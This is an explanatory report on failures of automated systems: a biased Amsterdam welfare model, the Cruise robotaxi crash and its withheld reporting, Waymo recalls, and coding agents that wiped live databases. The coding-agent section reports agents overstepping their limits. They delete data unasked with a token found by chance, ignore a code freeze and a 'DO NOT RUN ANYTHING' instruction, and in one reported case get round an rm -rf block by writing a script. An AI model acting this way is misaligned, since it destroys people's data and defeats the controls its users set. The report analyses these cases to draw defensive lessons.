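When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who were biased too. Before the pilot, while building the model, the city had measured caseworkers' errors and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first version of Smart Check. During the pilot, the city couldn't compare the model's and caseworkers' biases on the same applications because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening.

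Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thinks the city avoided the question by cancelling the project. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of welfare recipients, didn't dispute that caseworkers discriminate. She said her group had always said so but had still opposed the algorithm.

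Chen's point is a strong objection to returning to the old process unchanged, but a weaker argument for Smart Check. In the pilot, Smart Check's wrongful flags fell disproportionately on the same groups as the caseworkers' had, and it flagged more people overall. A fairer comparison would have Smart Check and caseworkers screen the same applications, with investigators who don't know which of the two raised each flag.

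The city has safeguards against human bias. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, a second person checks every decision on a welfare application, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about religion or origin. The second person can catch an unreasonable decision but sees one file at a time, and a 22% difference between men and women only shows up across hundreds of files. Complaints don't reveal it either, because applicants can't tell from their own case whether the city investigates people like them more often. The welfare department received 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people, and since 2020 only four had mentioned discrimination in their subject description. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several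 times by June 2025.

### Hiring tools and systems without bias tests

Hiring software can have the same label problem as the hospital score. Obermeyer and colleagues noted in 2019 that such tools learn to predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect prejudice. A tool that perfectly predicts a biased manager's hiring decisions is still unfair. The Pulitzer Center's 2025 story lists the rejection of nonwhite job applicants in the US among the documented harms of automated assessment.

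Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening staff with AI unless the tool has been audited for bias. Such an audit needs a measure of fairness. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb for hiring that Kusner and Loftus describe as the 80% rule, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If unflagged welfare applications count as accepted, the original Smart Check accepted 65.4% of Dutch applicants and 47.0% of non-Dutch applicants. The ratio is 72%, so it would have failed. The rule is easy to apply because it needs no label for the correct decision, but for the same reason it can't show whether a tool is choosing the right people within each group.

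Many public bodies have done less checking than Amsterdam. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. The reporters' 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and the city eventually suspended the system. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes.

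## A safety rule that made a crash worse: the Cruise robotaxi in 2023

Smart Check and the hospital score learned their behaviour from past records. Self-driving cars also learn from data, but their developers write fixed rules as well for events they can foresee, such as what the car should do after a collision. Such a rule can work well in nearly every crash but do great harm in one the developers never imagined. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman and stopped. It then followed its rule for collisions and pulled over while she was still underneath.

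Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), developed and operated the taxi. It hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. It released both reports in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and judges the car's design more harshly than Exponent did. It recommends assuming that both reports put the company in the best possible light. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) notes that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

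### Second by second

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was at a red light on Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

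| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she pauses in front of the Nissan | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
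| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

(Exponent's summary has the Nissan braking 0.1 seconds after it hit the woman. The detailed section puts this 0.1 seconds after she came off the car, which is the timing Koopman uses.)

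A human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimates that drivers need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and at this speed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Even a driver who began reacting when the Nissan hit her would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, and would have had only 2.9.

A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had issued the brake command by the moment she landed in its lane, but it did so about half a second later. The firm also concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because braking when the Nissan hit her would have left two seconds to spare.

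Koopman finds earlier errors as well. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time the woman was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the robotaxi reached her. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

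### From a frontal crash to a pull-over

The robotaxi made its worst perception error at the moment of impact. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the last known positions of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the robotaxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

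By then the robotaxi had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what followed. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The rule therefore allowed the car to drive on by itself after hitting what might be a pedestrian, as long as it had classified the collision as a side impact.

The software would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact. Because it mistook the impact for a side impact, it attempted an "outermost lane stop" instead, in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb. The robotaxi was already in that lane and could have satisfied the rule by staying where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove the car on to find another. If either the impact location or the map had been right,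 the car would probably not have moved.

Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Cruise also had a commercial reason to keep its cars out of the way, since its robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in the street and held up traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that the intense criticism of these incidents influenced the design.

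The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. Cruise's designers seem to have been thinking of the danger from other traffic, which is usually a reason to move the car out of the way. When a person is under the car, it should stay where it is, because every foot of movement injures her further.

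Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, but it used "fault" in a narrow sense. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the specification itself was faulty, because the rule did not account for a situation in which following it would be disastrous. This makes the rule a mistake in Reason's sense. The wrong map label may have been a slip, though nobody has published how it got there. The car followed the rule exactly as written, as some agents do with commands in plain language.

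### The checks that were missing

The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it pulled away, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Contractors in Arizona who helped Cruise's cars remotely were connected within five seconds of the impact, but one later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". If the software had waited for their approval, they could have kept the car where it was.

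The car also had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost her a few feet away, just after another car hit her. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

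A check meant for mechanical trouble finally stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Koopman notes that without that check, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman proposes that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who could be underneath. Waiting briefly for a remote assistant would serve the same purpose. A car would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, but only until somebody looked at the cameras. He also thinks Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early, since one could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact.

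Cruise's chief executive was right that the crash was an "extremely rare event". In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that its software could cause another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles, so it could have tested its cars for years without seeing one. But a larger fleet would reach that distance sooner. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put the driving of Cruise's competitor Waymo at about two million miles a week. At that rate, an equally rare failure would occur between once every five weeks and about once a year.

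The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise changed the part that detects collisions and said the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise's handling of the crash was a separate human failure. The company first classified the crash as minor, although a contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Managers abandoned the company's incident playbook, which one employee called "too manually intensive", and focused on news stories that blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan.

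At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials that day, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the meetings without explaining what it showed. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a shorter version that left out the dragging.

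Federal rules also required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from the report it filed the next day and from another it filed ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company paused all its driverless operations. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

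Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it didn't find that anyone had deliberately misled them. That conclusion now looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. California's utilities commission fined the company $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, a total of $112,500, which was the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024).

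All three penalties were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for the rule that led the car to drag the woman. She received more than $8 million in a settlement, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). NHTSA also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, prompted by two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

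### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have since had trouble with a much more predictable situation, a stopped school bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo admitted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

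In the same filing, Waymo describes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that a rule about getting out of the way may have interfered with the rule about waiting, but doesn't establish the cause. As in the Cruise crash, the car was right to stop but moved off too soon. Waymo's mistake is harder to excuse because every learner driver has to know the rules about school buses.

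NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. Given how many miles the fleet was driving, the regulator thought earlier cases were very likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon listed 19 cases, and Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at the times the district had requested. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its latest software had fixed the problem (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

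Waymo had finished installing that software on November 17, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. But a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations in Austin continued, and the count reached 23. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents from January 12 and 14, 2026.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update was an adequate fix (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The update didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped. NHTSA hasn't published a total, and a count of incidents is hard to interpret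 without the number of buses the cars met before and after. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026. In May it reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even if the water could be too deep to cross (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but in deep water the car can lose control. According to NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. Such restrictions are a useful stopgap when a rule fails in known conditions, because engineers can keep the car out of those conditions before they know how to repair the rule.

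In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways in San Francisco and Phoenix. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes the failures to software that couldn't recognise the closures, which would make them mainly perception errors.

The problem came back in the autumn. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, after three cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo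 issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

The second recall involved another car that stopped and then moved too soon. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the robotaxis, 4,488 in all, had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer's signal overrides the traffic light, so a car that goes back to obeying the light is following a rule that no longer applies. Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals when the recalls became public, but was still working on the fix for closed lanes. It said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

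## Coding agents that deleted live data, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent can run almost any command its user could type, including one that deletes a database. In early 2026, agents running Claude models deleted the live data of two small organisations, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. The owner of each published a detailed account of what the agent did and what it had been told.

### Terraform and its state file

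Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* explains that this program can create or destroy entire set-ups, including networks, databases and servers.

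An engineer who uses Terraform writes a configuration that lists every resource that should exist, such as a database, and Terraform creates whatever is missing. To work out what is missing, Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the resources it already manages.

The command "plan" compares the configuration with the state file and prints the changes needed, and "apply" makes them. "Destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file, whether or not anyone is using it, so the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in the folder.

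### How the course platform disappeared

On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second project's website to AWS, as he recounts in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Claude advised him to keep the new project separate, but he added it to the DataTalks.Club setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers. He believed the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old laptop, so Terraform on the new computer treated everything in the configuration as missing. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. Claude was already creating them, because he had turned off the setting that makes it ask permission before running commands. He stopped it partway through.

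This left some duplicates to clear up. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the new resources, not to touch production (the live system), and to show him the list first. He wrote that Claude reported finding the duplicates and was deleting them, which suggests that he never got to check the list.

Meanwhile Grigorev packed up the Terraform folder on his old laptop, copied it across and told Claude to use it for comparison. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

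| Moment | What the state file listed | What "destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| First run on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped the run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After Claude unpacked the old folder | The live platform | The live platform |

Claude had been removing the duplicates one by one and got stuck. "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy," it wrote, adding that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. That reasoning would have been sound before the state file changed. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run, which deleted the database, the network and the servers.

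He wasn't worried at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 AM, but the backups had been deleted along with it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. It took 24 hours to restore the data, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake left the state file missing, which alone could only have produced duplicates. The database was lost because Grigorev also handed over the old folder before the cleanup was finished, and Claude unpacked it in the wrong place and then chose a command that depended on it.

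Grigorev had told Claude to leave production alone, and an agent that followed those words literally would have spared the database. Terraform executed its commands literally, but Claude broke its instruction, apparently without realising it, which makes this a mistake in the sense that Shah, Irpan and colleagues use.

Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He told Rootly that he had seen the command and hadn't stopped it, but also that he would never have unpacked the old file there and run "destroy" if he had been working by hand. The second point suggests he is being too generous. Claude had unpacked the file, so its session record contained the information it needed, while Grigorev didn't know anything had changed.

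### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and keeping track of vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

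The agent ran into a login credential that didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also worked for every other command, including deletion.

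The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service. The API didn't require confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest one Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

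When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the live system shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and said it had violated every principle it was given.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to be careful with details that came from the chatbot. Some of the confession is easy to check, since a log of the session would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. The confession is less reliable about the agent's motive, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry question that invited an apology. Any reasoning it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

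The rule is also narrower than Crane suggests. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally forbid what the agent did. But whoever wrote it surely cared about more than git, and an agent that considered its purpose would have stopped. The confession also opened by quoting an instruction never to guess. If that was one of PocketOS's rules, as seems likely, the agent did disobey it.

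Mostly, though, the PocketOS agent guessed. It assumed that the volume belonged to staging and that deleting it would solve the problem, and it acted without checking either assumption. Claude at DataTalks.Club was trying to do a cleanup that its user had ordered, but nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything, so its mistake wasn't taking an instruction too literally.

### Railway's side of the story

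Railway soon recovered the database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps its own offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He also acknowledged that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but that a deletion through the API took effect at once.

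Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. If he is right, PocketOS could have used one, but he conceded that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Crane accepted part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026). He blamed Cursor and Railway for the rest and compared their safeguards to nonexistent airbags that a customer has paid for.

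Other accounts are less precise about these details. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary written by AI, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, although the agent's worst error was about which system it was deleting from. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the live environment. According to Crane, nobody meant to give it that access, and the agent found it by itself. A Tom's Hardware headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes Claude as going "rogue", which suggests defiance more than a bad guess.

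### Replit and the autumn of 2026

An earlier case looks more like disobedience. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part", and Replit's chief executive responded to the report. If the agent had been told to respect the freeze, it didn't need to guess what its user wanted.

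Crane cites another example from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, the feature that should have limited the agent to planning. An ordinary programming error had therefore disabled the safeguard that would have blocked the commands when the agent disobeyed.

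Three more stories appeared in the autumn of 2026. Two of them rest on one person's report, and the third may not involve AI.

In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) gives the likely cause. The developer had told Claude to change only a test copy, but the copy contained a Windows directory junction, a folder that leads to another folder. A program that deletes files through a junction deletes the originals. If this account is right, Claude's commands were meant only for the test copy, which wasn't properly separate from the real files.

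In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's apology, in which it blamed its "own carelessness". Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting the notes, so Claude can't have been following the command literally here either. Baude got the files back from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

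The third story concerned the second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. In October the newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources saying that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated Aftonbladet's report that the deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a backup that hadn't worked. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) fairly pointed out that TV4's first comments didn't rule out AI. But Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that TV4 then investigated and found that no AI was involved. TV4 has an interest in the matter, but its programme director spoke on the record, unlike Aftonbladet's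 sources, so the season probably doesn't belong on a list of AI failures.

### Why access limits work better than written rules

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and he is right. A written rule is part of the text the model reads, so it can make some actions less likely only if it is still in the model's input and covers the situation. Summer Yue's instruction to wait failed because the software had dropped it from the conversation. The rule PocketOS relied on mentioned only git.

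Even a well-written rule can fail if an agent has enough chances to break it. Suppose an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the times it applies. Over 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An access limit doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour in this way, because the server checks the agent's token and rejects any deletion request the token doesn't permit.

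Blocking particular commands is less reliable. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post by someone who had blocked "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. When OpenAI's Codex ran into the block, it wrote a small Python program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand but plausible, because a filter has to anticipate every way to delete a folder, and there are many. If the agent's account has no permission to change the folder, none of them will work.

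Under the principle of least privilege, the agent at PocketOS would have had a token that worked only in staging. This would have prevented the deletion however badly the agent guessed, provided it could not find a token with broader access. An agent that can read every file on a developer's machine effectively has every password saved there, so Crane was right to call the key on the computer a mistake.

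Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says they can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, which restricts where a token works but not necessarily what it can do there. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its database. Crane therefore wants tokens that allow only certain operations, so that one for managing domains can't access storage.

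People can also misjudge access limits. PocketOS believed its token only gave access to domains, and learned that it didn't when the database was deleted. A safer test would have been to create an empty volume and try to delete it with the token.

### Separate systems and backups

Least privilege is easier to apply if the test and live systems are fully separate. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the same token worked in both staging and production. Grigorev had separate databases for development and production, but managed them in one Terraform state, so a single "destroy" command covered everything.

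He told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would use a separate AWS account for each environment, which would make this kind of deletion technically impossible. He thinks that is too much work for a project he runs alone, so he has put the new project in a separate Terraform set-up but kept the same account. This is reasonable for student homework, provided the backups would survive another deletion.

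At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the command that deleted the data also removed the owner's access to the backups. Both owners got their data back only because their hosting companies had kept copies the owners couldn't see. Neither had known he could count on those copies, and Crane spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether recovery was possible.

A backup is much more useful if the agent can't delete it with the same command or password as the live data. Grigorev now keeps copies in separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on versioning there, so earlier versions of a file remain after someone deletes it.

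He now also tests whether he can restore the backups, which he had never fully done before the incident. AWS still makes a backup at 2 AM, and at about 3 AM a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program runs a simple query to make sure the database works, then stops it to save money. Each morning he has a recent copy he can start if the live database fails.

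### Asking before deleting

When an agent must be able to delete things, the obvious safeguard is to ask a person first. Terraform's "destroy" command normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the command that was run as "auto-approve", which skips the question. The list would have included his production database, and he might well have spotted it, since earlier that evening he had noticed that a plan to create a hundred resources made no sense.

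The usual objection is that people who have to confirm everything stop reading what they confirm. Suppose a developer gets 200 permission requests a day, and one in 20,000 would do serious damage. That is one dangerous request every 100 working days. At ten seconds per request, catching it would take about 55 hours of reading. Few people will keep that up, and some will switch the requests off, as Grigorev did.

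His experience supports the objection only in part. He is an expert who teaches Terraform, and he still found it worthwhile to let the agent work without asking. But he did read Claude's message announcing that it would run "destroy", and he agreed with it. The message named the command and gave a sensible reason, but it didn't list what the command would delete, which he needed to know. Fewer interruptions wouldn't have helped him. One case can't show how often people approve requests without reading them, but it suggests that the content of a request matters as well as the number of requests.

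A developer could require confirmation only for irreversible actions and have each request list what will be lost. If only two of the 200 daily requests involved such actions, reading both would take 20 seconds a day.

The confirmation also has to come from a person. Crane suggests several methods, including having the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a careless human, but an agent can type it just as easily. A text message is safer, as long as the agent can't read the user's messages. In a Hacker News comment reproduced on Brian Lovin's site, one user objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE" and that the check belongs in the program that sends the request. A check there would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent wrote the request itself and could have left the check out.

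Since the incident, Railway has allowed deletions through its API to be undone for 48 hours, just like those on its website, and it delays deleting the backups too. The delay helps even if nobody is paying attention when the data is deleted, as long as someone notices the loss within two days. PocketOS noticed almost immediately. The delay is less useful for a file that nobody opens for months.

Grigorev has also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which blocks deletion of the database until someone turns the protection off. He admits that a person can still turn it off with a command, and so could an agent with the same permissions. As his main safeguard, he therefore no longer lets Claude run Terraform commands or write Terraform files, and he reads and runs every plan himself. He told Rootly that overconfidence in his own Terraform skills remains a problem.

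## How literally AI systems take instructions: the old warning and recent tests

The agents that deleted live data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS guessed wrongly about what they were deleting. An older worry is nearly the opposite, that machines will do exactly what they are told.

### The purpose put into the machine

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes word for word. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should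 have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that if we can't effectively interrupt a machine once it has started, we had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation of it". The condition reflects his worry about speed. A machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing and knows to press the stop button. The PocketOS agent and the Cruise robotaxi both acted too quickly for anyone to stop them.

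Wiener also argued that a machine can produce things people haven't put into it. By 1960, some draughts programs adjusted their own strategy and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. A designer can therefore write the rules for winning without foreseeing how the machine will win. Wiener warned that a military machine that learned from a war game with badly chosen rules might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

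Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by imagining a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets a specified result. Its owner's mother is in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photo of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from it.

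The pump is less likely to erase a future in which she gets further away, which favours the explosion.

| Future | Natural chance | Chance the pump keeps it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her 20 metres away | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| An explosion throws her 60 metres away | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The explosion starts out a hundred times less likely than the rescue and ends up ten times more likely.

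Distance is a proxy here, like medical spending in the hospital score, and adding exceptions doesn't repair it. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The owner cares about her life, her health, her peace of mind and the family dog, and can't list in advance every way to harm them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", but he exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. An everyday program that can only rename files is a weak genie in this sense, and so, to some extent, is an agent with narrow permissions.

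### Would a clever system know better?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore argued that such stories contradict themselves. The title refers to an example by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore objected that a machine clever enough to do this against our will would also be clever enough to know that we didn't mean it.

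Loosemore's more careful argument is that an intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip contradicted their intentions, it should take this as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care". Loosemore expected workable minds to balance many weak constraints at once, as human brains do, instead of serving one explicit goal. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, called Loosemore's point important, though he wrote that he understood it only after long discussions.

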